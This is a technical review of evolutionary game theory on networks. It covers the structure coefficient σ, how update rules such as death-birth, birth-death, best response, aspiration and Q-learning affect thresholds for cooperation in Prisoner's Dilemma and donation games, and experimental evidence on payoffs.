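Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, study populations in which players occasionally adopt a random strategy instead of copying one, so neither strategy disappears for good. Selection favours cooperation, in their sense, if cooperators make up more than half of the population on average over a very long time. Under weak selection, this happens when

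σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and how often players adopt random strategies, but not on the payoffs.

If these random changes are very rare, the whole population has the same strategy nearly all the time. Selection then favours cooperation if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

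The coefficient σ is the weight of games between players with the same strategy, where the payoff is R or P, relative to games between players with different strategies, where the payoff is S or T. In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, and no Prisoner's Dilemma can meet the condition, because T + P is always larger than R + S. When σ is above 1, players in effect meet others with the same strategy more often, which helps cooperators.

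With R = 1 and P = 0, the condition becomes T − S < σ. Its boundary is a straight line across the payoff plane. When σ = 1, the line passes through S = 0, T = 1, where all four games meet. A larger σ moves the line up into the Prisoner's Dilemma. Equivalently, Rapoport and Chammah's index, (R − P)/(T − S), must be larger than 1/σ.

The proof needs three assumptions:

- The chance of each possible change varies smoothly with w when w is close to zero.
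- The update rule treats the two strategies alike, apart from their payoffs.
- If the only payoff in the game is 1 for a cooperator who meets a defector, selection does not work against cooperators.

The first assumption makes the condition linear. The average share of cooperators depends on how much time the population spends in each arrangement of strategies. Every payoff affects these times only after multiplication by w. For very small w, the terms with w² are negligible, and what remains is w times a weighted sum of the four payoffs. Without selection the average share is one half, because the two strategies differ only in name. Selection therefore favours cooperation if

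m₁R + m₂S > m₃T + m₄P

for some constants m₁ to m₄.

Exchanging the names of the strategies exchanges R with P and S with T, so selection favours defection if m₁P + m₂T > m₃S + m₄R. It favours cooperation if the reverse holds, which means

m₄R + m₃S > m₂T + m₁P.

The two conditions for cooperation must be consistent for all payoffs, which requires m₁ = m₄ and m₂ = m₃. Dividing by m₂ gives the formula, with σ = m₁/m₂. The third assumption ensures that m₂ is not negative, so the division does not reverse the inequality.

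Death-birth updating, birth-death updating and the Fermi rule all meet these assumptions. Imitate-the-best does not, because even the smallest lead in score decides whom a player copies. Proportional imitation in its usual form does not meet them either, because shrinking all the payoffs leaves its copying probabilities unchanged, so selection never becomes weak.

### One line is enough to find σ

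Since σ does not depend on the payoffs, a modeller can measure it in one game and apply it to every other. Tarnita and colleagues include the weak form among the games that suffice. There the condition is simply b < σ, so the temptation at which cooperators make up half of the population is σ itself. In the donation game, where b is the benefit, the condition for σ above 1 is

b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1).

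Suppose that simulations of the weak form put the threshold at 1.5. With the same network and update rule, the benefit in the donation game must then be more than 5 times the cost. The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 fail because (T − S)/(R − P) is 2.5, which is above 1.5.

To check the formula, Tarnita and colleagues simulated games with S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 on networks of five to ten players. They used w = 0.005 and averaged two million runs for each game. The boundary was a straight line, as predicted, even on an irregular random network, where σ was 1.636 under death-birth updating and 0.559 under birth-death updating. Frequent random changes of strategy shifted the line. On a ring of five players with death-birth updating, σ is 1.4 when such changes are rare, but was 1.271 when a fifth of new players chose at random.

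For some update rules, σ can even come from simulations without a game. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (2011) uses a method for populations in which players compete across the whole population instead of locally. The payoffs are switched off, and the simulation counts how often cooperators meet each other (I_CC, with each pair counted twice) and how often they meet defectors (I_CD). With N_D defectors in the population,

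σ = average of (I_CC × N_D) / average of (I_CD × N_D).

The strategies are then mere labels, and σ measures how strongly copying brings together players with the same label.

### Thresholds on large networks

Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation to calculate thresholds for networks where everyone has k neighbours. The method tracks the overall share of cooperators, x, and the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. It assumes that players two links apart affect each other only through the player between them. This assumption is exact for an infinite network without loops.

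Under weak selection, players with the same strategy quickly form groups, while x changes slowly. The chance that a neighbour cooperates settles at

x + (1 − x)/(k − 1) for a cooperator, and x − x/(k − 1) for a defector.

With four neighbours and x = 1/2, on average 2/3 of a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators, compared with 1/3 of a defector's. The difference is always 1/(k − 1), so among k − 1 neighbours a cooperator has on average one more cooperator than a defector has. The table gives the results for large networks when random changes of strategy are rare.

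| Update rule | σ with k neighbours | σ with 4 neighbours | Weak form, 4 neighbours | Donation game, 4 neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death-birth | (k + 1)/(k − 1) | 5/3 | b below 5/3 | b/c above 4 |
| Imitation with own score | (k + 3)/(k + 1) | 7/5 | b below 7/5 | b/c above 6 |
| Birth-death and Fermi | 1 | 1 | b below 1 | Never |

In the donation game, the general conditions for selection to favor cooperation are b/c > k under death-birth updating and b/c > k + 2 under imitation. Under birth-death updating and the Fermi rule, selection would favor cooperation in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma only if the temptation were below 1, and the game would then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

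With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, selection favours cooperation only if σ is above 2.5. With three neighbours, σ is 2 under death-birth updating, 1.5 under imitation and 1 under the other two rules, and it never rises as neighbours are added. Selection therefore works against cooperation with these payoffs on every large network of this kind where players have three or more neighbours. With four neighbours and death-birth updating, the temptation would have to fall from 5 to below 10/3 for selection to favour cooperation. On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, death-birth updating gives σ = (3N − 8)/N for N players. This is above 2.5 when N is greater than 16, so selection can favour cooperation there with the standard payoffs.

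Death-birth updating with four neighbours and imitate-the-best with eight neighbours at a straight border give the same condition, T − S < 5/3, by coincidence. With eight neighbours, death-birth updating gives σ = 9/7, so the condition becomes b below about 1.29 in the weak form and b/c above 8 in the donation game.

Small populations are harder for cooperators. From earlier results for the donation game, Tarnita and colleagues obtain a critical ratio of

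b/c = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

under death-birth updating. With four neighbours this is about 4.3 for 100 players and 6 for 20. With eight players or fewer, no benefit is large enough. Under birth-death updating σ is (N − 2)/N, slightly below 1, because a player cannot meet itself and so meets its own strategy a little less often than the other one.

Networks with unequal degrees don't always follow the formula. Nowak and colleagues note that replacing k with the average degree seems to work in simulations if degrees do not vary too much. This substitution fails for a star, in which one hub is linked to every other node. The star's average degree is close to 2, so the formula would give a σ near 3, but Tarnita and colleagues prove that σ is 1 under death-birth updating.

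Payoffs matter on the star only when the hub dies. If an outer player dies, the hub always fills the place because it is the only neighbour. If the hub dies, the outer players compete to replace it, but each of them has played only with the hub. Defectors therefore always earn more than cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because T > R if the hub cooperated and P > S if it defected. The hub's high total score, which helped cooperation so much on scale-free networks in the weak form of the game, has no effect.

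### Being favoured and surviving

The critical value of b in the weak form is not the temptation at which cooperators die out. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that a very large network under weak selection behaves like a well-mixed population playing a different game. With R = 1 and P = 0, the sucker's payoff rises from S to S + Δ and the temptation falls from T to T − Δ. Under death-birth updating,

Δ = (k + 1 + S − T)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

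In the weak form with four neighbours, Δ is (5 − b)/10. At b = 1.5 it is 0.35, which gives an effective S of 0.35 and an effective T of 1.15. These payoffs define a snowdrift game, in which cooperators settle at 70% of the population. Their share falls to 50% at b = 5/3 and 30% at b = 2, and they die out only when b reaches 5.

There are further thresholds in between, where a single cooperator's chance of taking over crosses 1/N, the value expected by pure chance, and where a single defector's does. The table lists the temptation at each threshold, calculated from the formulas of Ohtsuki and Nowak and of Ohtsuki and colleagues.

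| What changes in the weak form with 4 neighbours | Death-birth | Imitation with own score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defectors begin to persist alongside cooperators | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| A single defector's chance of taking over rises above 1/N | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Selection stops favouring cooperation | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| A single cooperator's chance of taking over falls below 1/N | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| Cooperators die out | 5 | 2.33 |

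The first and last rows apply to populations so large that chance hardly matters, and the middle three to selection so weak that chance dominates. In the donation game, all five thresholds coincide because the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors does not depend on how many others cooperate. They fall at b/c = 4 for death-birth updating and 6 for imitation, which correspond to normalised temptations of 1.33 and 1.20. A paper can therefore report a single critical value for the donation game, but for the weak form it needs to specify which threshold it is reporting.

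Two strict Prisoner's Dilemmas from Ohtsuki and Nowak show the same problem under death-birth updating with three neighbours, for which σ is 2. With T = 8, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, (T − S)/(R − P) is exactly 2, and the population settles at half cooperators. With T = 16, R = 15, P = 8 and S = 0, the ratio is about 2.29, so selection favours defection, but cooperators still take over if they start above 5/7 of the population. Comparing the ratio with σ shows which strategy does better overall, but not whether the two can coexist or whether the starting share matters.

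Roca and colleagues use the same formulas to ask how much of the Prisoner's Dilemma region a network changes. They swap the labels of death-birth updating and imitation, so their remark that imitation is the most favourable rule should refer to death-birth updating. Under death-birth updating, full defection persists on the network if S is below −1/(k − 1) and T is above 1 + 1/(k − 1). With eight neighbours (k = 8), 1/(k − 1) is about 0.14, so most of the region is unaffected.

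Even where selection favours cooperation, the advantage is small because the analysis assumes that payoffs matter little. One example is the weak form with b = 1.5, 100 players, four neighbours each, death-birth updating and w = 0.01. By the approximation of Ohtsuki and colleagues, a single cooperator takes over in about 1.23% of cases and a single defector in about 0.98%, compared with 1% by chance.

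### How far away the competitors are

The thresholds differ because a cooperator competes with individuals two links away under death-birth updating, but with its immediate neighbours under birth-death updating and the Fermi rule. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up kc in total. On average, it has one more cooperating neighbour than a defector two links away, so its payoff is higher by b − kc, which is positive if b/c > k. A defector next to it also receives b from the cooperator itself, which cancels this advantage and leaves the cooperator's payoff lower by kc on average, however large b is.

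The same distances matter if payoffs affect deaths instead of births. But if the game affects births and survival through two different sets of payoffs, one coefficient is not enough. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) notes that the condition then has two weights, one for each step of the life cycle.

Players can also play on one network and compete on another. Tarnita and colleagues consider players who each play with h partners and copy from g neighbours, with l people in both groups. Under death-birth updating in a large population, cooperation needs b/c > gh/l. If everyone plays with four people and copies from the same four, the threshold is the usual 4. If only two of the four are the same, it rises to 8. If none are, no benefit is large enough to sustain cooperation, because cooperators no longer play mainly with others who share their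 strategy.

### Rules in between

A cooperator's fate should not depend on whether a modeller draws the birth or the death first, since real populations do not follow either order strictly. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, therefore mixed the two rules. Each step uses death-birth updating with some probability, here written δ, and birth-death updating otherwise. In the donation game, the leads in the two cases average to δb − kc, so cooperation needs

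b/c > k/δ.

With four neighbours and an equal mixture of birth-death and death-birth steps, cooperation is favoured only if the benefit is more than 8 times the cost. If only one step in ten is death-birth, the threshold rises to 40 times. Zukewich and colleagues conclude that only pure birth-death updating differs in kind, and that results based on it may not survive small changes to the rule. They attribute this difference to competition between relatives. A cooperator's help lets its neighbours have more offspring, but these offspring displace players nearby, who are often cooperators too. The thresholds for the other mixtures still differ widely, and a ratio of 40 may be out of reach in practice.

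Zukewich and colleagues also find that, under weak selection, no mixture of the rules makes a network harmful to cooperation in any of the games they study, including the snowdrift game. Ohtsuki and Nowak, however, find that birth-death updating can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. These results are compatible because Zukewich and colleagues ask which strategy is more likely to take over, while Ohtsuki and Nowak calculate the share of cooperators at which the population settles.

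Under birth-death updating, the network increases the majority strategy's share. In the drivers' version of the snowdrift game with four neighbours, a population that would have 80% cooperators if well mixed ends up with 100%, and one that would have 20% ends up with 0%. This resembles Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 finding that a lattice helped cooperators at low temptations and harmed them at higher ones. Under death-birth updating and imitation, weak selection always raises the share of cooperators in this game.

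Another way to connect the rules is through what players know. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out that the usual rules assume information about either all neighbours or just one. In their formula, a player consults s neighbours and gives a weight θ to its own fitness. For weak selection on a large network without short loops, that formula leads to the condition

b/c > k + 2s(k − 1)θ/[(s − 1)(1 − θ)].

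The first term comes from the contest among the neighbours, and the second from the player comparing itself with them. Setting s = k and θ = 1/(k + 1) gives k + 2, the result for imitation. The table shows the required ratio for four neighbours.

| Weight on own fitness, θ | Consults 4 neighbours | Consults 2 | Consults 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | Payoffs have no effect |
| 0.2 | 6 | 7 | Never |
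| 0.5 | 12 | 16 | Never |

If players ignore their own fitness, consulting two neighbours is as good for cooperation as consulting all four. When players consult only one neighbour, neighbours no longer compete with each other, and only the comparison between adjacent players remains, as under the Fermi rule.

Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) review this work in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* and list a 2014 paper by Débarre, Hauert and Doebeli as another attempt to unify the update rules. They also cite two 2025 papers that extend the replicator equation on networks to new update rules. These approaches turn a choice between rules into a choice of value for δ, s or θ, which a researcher could in principle estimate for a real population, but none of them removes the dependence on the rule.

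### Networks of any shape

Coalescent theory is a newer method that doesn't need pair approximation's assumptions of an infinite population, equal degrees and no triangles. It starts from copying with no selection, where each player's strategy comes from an earlier player through a chain of copies. Tracing two players' strategies back in time gives two random walks through the network, which eventually meet at a common source. The sooner the walks are likely to meet, the more likely the two players are to share a strategy.

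In the method Wang, Li and Szolnoki describe, the researcher first derives a general condition for cooperation from the update rule, then inserts the payoffs to find which meeting times matter, and finally solves a system of equations for these times on the given network.

For death-birth updating and the donation game with averaged payoffs, the condition comes to

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁),

where tₙ is the average meeting time for two players at the ends of a random walk of n links. The cost depends on t₂ because competitors are two links apart. The benefit depends on t₁ and t₃ because a player's helpers are one link from it and three links from its competitor.

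On a lattice where all N positions are equivalent, t₁ is N − 1, t₂ is N − 2 and t₃ is N − 3 + N/k. These values give (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), the critical ratio for small populations given above. This ratio does not depend on whether the lattice contains triangles, so the rule b/c > k also holds for large eight-neighbour lattices, although pair approximation cannot establish this. On a star, a walk of one or three links always ends at the hub if it starts at an outer player, and at an outer player if it starts at the hub. Therefore t₃ equals t₁, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

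Triangles do matter in other games. Wang, Li and Szolnoki give the example of the public goods game, in which groups of players contribute to a shared pool. The exact condition for this game includes the clustering coefficient, which the pair approximation result lacks.

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) applies coalescent theory to 1.3 million random networks and converts each critical ratio into σ. It compares the results with two shortcuts for estimating σ, one using the average degree and the other using the average degree of a randomly chosen player's neighbours. On a large star of N players, the first shortcut gives a σ near 3. Almost every player's neighbour is the hub, which has N − 1 links, so the second correctly gives a σ close to 1.

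The starting arrangement can matter too. For networks where every node has the same number of neighbors, *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* compares the chance that cooperators take over when starting from a given arrangement with the chance that defectors take over when the two strategies swap places. As Richter explains, σ then depends on the arrangement, and the formulas above are for a single cooperator.

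### When selection is stronger

Results for weak selection may not hold in ordinary simulations. Under the Fermi rule, σ is 1 and selection never favours cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki likewise found that the critical temptation on the four-neighbour lattice falls to 1 when noise is very large. At moderate noise, however, cooperators on the same lattice survive at temptations above 1. Birth-death updating also never favours cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma under weak selection, but about 18% of players cooperated under that rule in Hauert's 2006 simulations of such a game.

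One reason is that the population no longer stays close to random copying. Wang, Li and Szolnoki illustrate this with the weak form at b = 1.7 and death-birth updating on a 100 by 100 lattice. At β = 0.01, the pattern looks like random drift, and one strategy soon takes over. At β = 0.1, cooperators and defectors form a long-lasting mixture. Most curves of cooperation against temptation describe this kind of mixture, and we can learn little about it from the chance of a takeover.

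Exact calculations for stronger selection exist only for special networks such as stars, because the computation generally grows exponentially with the number of players. Pair approximation has a version for strong selection, but Wang, Li and Szolnoki note that it is not exact and rarely gives simple formulas. The theory is also still being extended to the average share of each strategy. The formula with σ determines only whether that share is above one half, and *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* develops an extension with two coefficients.

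With more than two strategies, the results also depend on the setting. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) confirms the formula with σ for two strategies on an infinite lattice. For three or more strategies, its condition is quadratic in the payoffs, while the corresponding condition for finite populations is linear.

Computing power limits the exact method even under weak selection. Finding the meeting times for N players involves an N² × N² matrix. According to Wang, Li and Szolnoki, a laptop runs out of memory at about 1,000 players, and the largest population analyzed this way in the literature has about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 players.

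## Players who do not copy success, and populations with several rules

Conditions such as b/c > k depend on copying, which places players with the same strategy next to each other. Players can instead revise their strategies by working out the best reply to their neighbours or by repeating whatever has worked for them before. Without copying, cooperators have less chance to form clusters, but a strategy that has died out can return.

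### Best replies in the strict game

Suppose that players use myopic best response. If n of a player's k neighbours cooperate, defecting earns more than cooperating by

(T − R)n + (P − S)(k − n).

In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma both differences are positive, so this sum is positive for every n. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and four neighbours, the sum is 4 + n. Every player who revises therefore defects and never has a reason to change back. Once everyone has revised, nobody cooperates. The argument holds for any order of revision and on any fixed network where each player has at least one neighbour.

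Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, simulated best response on lattices and on random, small-world and scale-free networks. When half the players cooperated at the start, the type of network made almost no difference in any of the four games.

With other starting shares, lattices did affect the stag hunt. In one run with eight neighbours, S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, cooperators took over from a starting share of one third, although they would need 43% in a well-mixed population. A defector on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours, so it earns 0.6 by defecting and would earn 0 by cooperating. At a step in the border, a defector has four cooperating neighbours, so it earns 0.8 by defecting but would earn 1.6 by cooperating. Cooperation therefore spreads along the border from the step.

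Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, finds that a network can hinder cooperation when players use myopic best response. The game is a snowdrift game with a third option, in which a player gives up some payoff to solve the problem alone. When players have few neighbours, cooperation often needs a larger benefit than it does in a well-mixed population. When players copy each other in the same game, networks instead widen the range in which cooperators survive.

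Under the logit rule, the noisy version of best response, some players cooperate by mistake. In the donation game with r = c/(b − c), defecting gains a player kr whatever its neighbours do. Each player therefore cooperates with probability

1/(1 + exp(βkr)).

With four neighbours, r = 0.1 and β = 10, this is 1.8%. Rearranging the links cannot change it as long as everyone keeps four neighbours.

### The tie in the weak form

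In the weak form, a player with n cooperating neighbours gains (b − 1)n by defecting, so a player with at least one cooperating neighbour defects whenever b is above 1. A player whose neighbours all defect scores 0 either way, so the outcome depends on how the modeller breaks the tie.

A four-by-four lattice with opposite edges joined is small enough to work out exactly. Each of the 16 players has four neighbours, everyone cooperates at the start, and players revise one at a time. The first player to revise can earn 4b by defecting or 4 by cooperating, so it defects. Others also switch to defection until no two cooperators are neighbours. The table shows the long-run outcome under four tie-breaking rules.

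| What a player does if all its neighbours defect | Cooperators among the 16 players |
| --- | --- |
| Defects | 0 |
| Keeps its current strategy | 1 to 8, depending on the order of revision |
| Picks either strategy with equal probability | 3.8 on average, constantly changing |
| Cooperates | 4, 5 or 8, depending on the order of revision |

Under the third rule, any change between two arrangements is as likely as its reverse, so all arrangements without neighbouring cooperators become equally likely. These 743 arrangements contain 2,832 cooperators in total, an average of 3.8 each, or 24% of the population.

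Eight cooperators form a checkerboard. Each defector earns 4b, while each cooperator earns 0 and would still earn 0 by defecting. These cooperators survive without playing each other, unlike those that form clusters when players copy success.

The numbers in the table do not depend on b, as long as b is above 1. A curve of cooperation against temptation would therefore be flat in that range, whereas copying successful players usually produces a threshold. *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* (2017) reports a similar minimum level of cooperation under the logit rule, in simulations and in approximate equations.

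Even a tiny loss from being exploited breaks the tie. At S = −0.01, a cooperator among four defectors scores −0.04 and would score 0 by defecting, so everyone ends up defecting. Such a small change usually has no effect under imitate-the-best. Noise makes the transition gradual. With K = 0.1, a player among four defectors cooperates with probability 50% at S = 0, 12% at S = −0.05 and 2% at S = −0.1. The weak form is therefore a poor approximation under this rule, even to games close to it.

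### Learning from one's own results

Aspiration rules need less information than best response because a player only has to compare its own payoff with a target level, called the aspiration. In the simplest version, win-stay-lose-shift, a player keeps its strategy if its payoff reaches that level and switches otherwise.

Universal defection cannot last under this rule if players aspire to more than the payoff for mutual defection. In the weak form, that payoff is 0, so a defector among defectors falls short of any positive aspiration and tries cooperating.

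A well-mixed population playing the donation game shows how the prediction changes with temptation. Suppose that a player with payoff π and aspiration A switches with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β(A − π)]).

The share of cooperators settles at the level where as many players switch to cooperation as switch to defection. The table gives this share for A = 0.5 and β = 2, using average payoffs.

| Normalised temptation | Fermi copying | Logit rule | Aspiration rule |
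| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0 | 45% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 0 | 12% | 33% |

Under the last two rules, cooperation declines gradually as temptation rises and does not disappear at a critical value. Under the aspiration rule, defectors are disappointed less often than cooperators, but some still switch to cooperation. *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate* (2018) likewise finds that aspiration rules can sustain cooperation in an infinite well-mixed population, where copying eliminates it.

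Network structure matters less when players do not copy each other. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (2020) derives the condition for selection to favour cooperation when payoffs have little influence on players' choices. For aspiration rules and noisy best response, the coefficients in this condition are the same on networks as in well-mixed populations. With two players per game, the condition is the formula with σ = 1. No Prisoner's Dilemma can meet it, so cooperators make up less than half of the population on average. One explanation is that, without copying, a cooperator's neighbours are no more likely to cooperate than a defector's under such weak selection.

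Cooperators can still survive at high temptations when selection is stronger. In *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2016), players with changing aspirations play the weak form of the Prisoner's Dilemma on a four-neighbour lattice. An approximate equation gives a stable share of about 21% cooperators at high temptation.

Other models combine aspirations with copying. Under win-stay-lose-learn, a dissatisfied player copies a neighbour instead of switching strategy. *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2020) lets players' aspirations adjust to their payoffs. Cooperators and defectors coexist stably when initial aspirations are low, but defection spreads rapidly when they are high. Satisfied players do not copy more successful neighbours, so low aspirations can keep cooperators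 from switching to defection.

Reinforcement learning uses a longer record of a player's own results. In Q-learning, a common form, a player stores an estimated value Q for each action in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another. After receiving a payoff π, it updates the value of the action it took to

(1 − α)Q + α(π + γQ′),

where Q′ is the highest value available in the next situation, α sets how fast the player learns, and γ how much it cares about the future. If α = 0.1 and γ = 0, for instance, a player who values defection at 2 and then earns 5 from it raises that value to 2.3.

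If neighbours do not react to what a player does, Q-learning favours defection for the same reason as best response. Neighbours who retaliate can change this. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing Tit-for-Tat does best by always cooperating if γ is above 2/3. Below 2/3, the player can do better by defecting.

*Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) mixes Q-learners with Tit-for-Tat players in a population where everyone has four neighbours. Q-learners with no Tit-for-Tat neighbours prefer defection in every situation. Those with one begin to cooperate, and those with two or more always prefer cooperation.

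*Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) uses the donation game and lets a player either copy a neighbour or try out a strategy for several rounds. Cooperation nearly vanishes when these trials are short and rises as they get longer. The number of rounds matters more than how much weight players give to the later ones. Short trials probably favour defection because a defector immediately saves the cost of helping all its neighbours, while any change in their behaviour takes longer to affect its payoff.

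*Learning and Innovative Elements of Strategy Adoption Rules Expand Cooperative Network Topologies* (Wang, Szalay and colleagues, 2008) found that Q-learning kept cooperation fairly stable across many types of network in repeated games. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a promising common framework for research on cooperation, trust and fairness. But the predictions of reinforcement learning depend on what players remember, how much they value the future and whether their neighbours respond, so it does not provide a single alternative to copying.

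### Mixing copying with best response

People in real populations may revise their choices in different ways. In *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, Amaral and Javarone (2017) permanently assigned each player one of two rules, Fermi copying or the logit rule, both with K = 0.1. They mainly used the weak form of the game on a four-neighbour lattice of 10,000 players.

With copiers alone, cooperation collapses at about T = 1.04. With logit players alone, some cooperators survive at higher values of T. When T is between about 0.8 and 1.03, an equal mixture of the two has less cooperation than either rule alone. Logit players scatter cooperators and defectors across the lattice, which breaks up the clusters that protect cooperating copiers and lets defecting copiers invade.

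Only a small part of this range belongs to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which requires T above 1. On a triangular lattice the range is wider, from 0.95 to 1.25. Amaral and Javarone also mapped the payoff plane for the square lattice and found that mixing the rules changed little in the Prisoner's Dilemma except near S = 0. The harm they found is therefore probably specific to games close to the weak form.

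In *Imitate or innovate*, Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018) let players change their update rule separately from their strategy. A player may adopt a neighbour's rule with a probability that depends on their payoffs. They leave out the Prisoner's Dilemma because it ends in full defection, after which neither rule has a payoff advantage.

In the snowdrift game, best response takes over in most of the region, while in the stag hunt copying generally does better. At T = 0.35 and S = −0.7, for example, cooperators who copy can invade defectors who use best response. The defectors at the border first adopt the copying rule, then copy their neighbours' cooperation.

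The winning rule can also change more than once as temptation rises. In the snowdrift game at S = 0.8, with a cost of 0.1 for using best response, raising T from 1 to 2 changes the winner from copying to best response, back to copying, and then to best response.

### Competition between ways of copying

Cardillo and colleagues tested whether competition between copying rules could identify the most plausible one. In their model, a player who copies a neighbour's strategy also adopts that neighbour's update rule. The three candidates were proportional imitation, imitate-the-best and payoff-proportional copying, in which a player picks a neighbour with probability proportional to the neighbour's score and ignores their own.

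Each simulation placed 5,000 players on a random network, a scale-free network or an intermediate type, with an average of six neighbours per player. Half the players cooperated at the start, all players revised their strategies at the same time, and two update rules competed in each run. The researchers varied b from 1 to 2 and the initial share of one rule from 0 to 1, both in steps of 0.025. They ran each combination 100 times, and each run lasted 4,000 rounds, followed by another 100 for measurement.

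Proportional imitation completely replaced payoff-proportional copying on every type of network and at every value of b, however few players used proportional imitation at first. The long-run level of cooperation was then the same as with proportional imitation alone.

A rule can win such a contest simply because its users rarely change. Suppose a player and all its neighbours have the same positive score, and half the neighbours use each rule. A player using payoff-proportional copying always copies someone, so it has a 50% chance of adopting proportional imitation. A player already using proportional imitation keeps its rule because no neighbour did better. Luis Moyano and Angel Sánchez had earlier tested the role of timing by letting some players use imitate-the-best only every ten steps. The frequency of changes explained only part of the outcome.

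The other two contests had less clear winners.

| Rules in competition | Random networks | Scale-free networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate-the-best and payoff-proportional copying | Both survive, the first among cooperators and the second among defectors | The same division, but imitate-the-best takes over at high b if more than about 60% start with it |
| Imitate-the-best and proportional imitation | Proportional imitation usually wins, but imitate-the-best can survive among cooperators near b = 1.3 | Proportional imitation wins at high b, while some users of imitate-the-best remain at lower b |

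Cardillo and colleagues explain the division in the first contest by suggesting that cooperators who use imitate-the-best survive by forming clusters. They add that defectors who use imitate-the-best cannot copy neighbours who score no more than they do, while defectors who use payoff-proportional copying can. But that difference alone would spread imitate-the-best among defectors, so it does not explain why the defectors outside the clusters end up with payoff-proportional copying.

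Competition between update rules can also change the level of cooperation. On scale-free networks, cooperation increased when a small share of players used imitate-the-best and the rest used proportional imitation. On random networks, mixing imitate-the-best with payoff-proportional copying led to less cooperation than imitate-the-best alone.

Cardillo and colleagues consider proportional imitation the most likely candidate of the three, but they did not test all three together or include best response or the Fermi rule. Even when rules compete, the modeller still has to choose how they spread. Danku and colleagues use the Fermi formula for every change of rule, while Cardillo and colleagues let each player's current rule determine whether that player adopts another.

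### Copying regardless of payoff

People may also copy a neighbour without considering how well that neighbour did, which physicists call the voter model. In *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation*, Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014) had players do this with probability q and otherwise use one of the three rules that Cardillo and colleagues had tested. They used random and scale-free networks of 3,000 players.

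They set T = 1.4, R = 1 and S = 0, and varied P from 0 to 0.5. Raising P changes both parts of the dilemma, since the scaled gain from exploiting rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the scaled loss from being exploited rises from 0 to 1.

When players otherwise copied their best neighbour, the population usually ended up all cooperating or all defecting, and full cooperation was common when P was low. At P = 0.05, a little payoff-blind copying slightly increased cooperation, but larger amounts reduced it. When P was low and q was high, cooperators and defectors continued to coexist. The time for one strategy to take over grew exponentially with population size, so this mixture would last indefinitely in a very large population.

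Payoff-blind copying instead reduced cooperation when mixed with proportional imitation. At most 15% of runs ended in full cooperation, and this share fell rapidly as q rose. When mixed with payoff-proportional copying, payoff-blind copying slightly increased cooperation or made little difference over a wider range of q.

These differences may depend on how easily the borders between strategies move. Under imitate-the-best, a border can freeze in a shape that stops cooperators from advancing. Occasional payoff-blind copying changes the shape and can restart the advance. Under proportional imitation, borders already change by chance, so payoff-blind copying helps less and mainly makes players' choices depend less on payoffs.

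Payoff-blind copying also differs from random errors. A player surrounded by cooperators can only copy cooperation, so payoff-blind copying never places a lone defector inside a cluster of cooperators. Random errors do, which is why they were so harmful to cooperation in Nowak and May's model.

Players can also adopt a strategy that is common among their neighbours instead of copying a random neighbour. Lin, Li and Chen (2025) combined this conformist rule with a payoff-based rule under weak selection. According to the American Institute of Physics, they found that even a very low probability of using the conformist rule kept a stable number of cooperators in the population. The share of cooperators rose with that probability, whatever the benefit of cooperation.

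## How people respond to payoffs and revise their choices

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets only the payoffs. People playing for real money decide which payoffs matter and how to revise their strategies, which the researcher would decide in a model. Experiments can therefore test whether temptation predicts how often people cooperate, and whether any of the update rules resembles how they revise their strategies.

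### Payoffs in games played once

People played the same game repeatedly in Rapoport and Chammah's experiments, published in 1965, and in much of the later work. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that repeated play gives people a strategic reason to cooperate early on, which makes the effect of the payoffs hard to isolate. A game played once with an anonymous stranger offers no such reason, yet many people still cooperate.

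Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. She defined temptation as the gain from exploiting, as a share of T, and risk as the loss from being exploited, as a share of P. Risk best explained why cooperation differed between one-shot games, while temptation best explained why it differed between games with a fixed number of rounds. In an earlier version, Mengel (2015) also found that people cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing strangers only when risk was high and temptation low.

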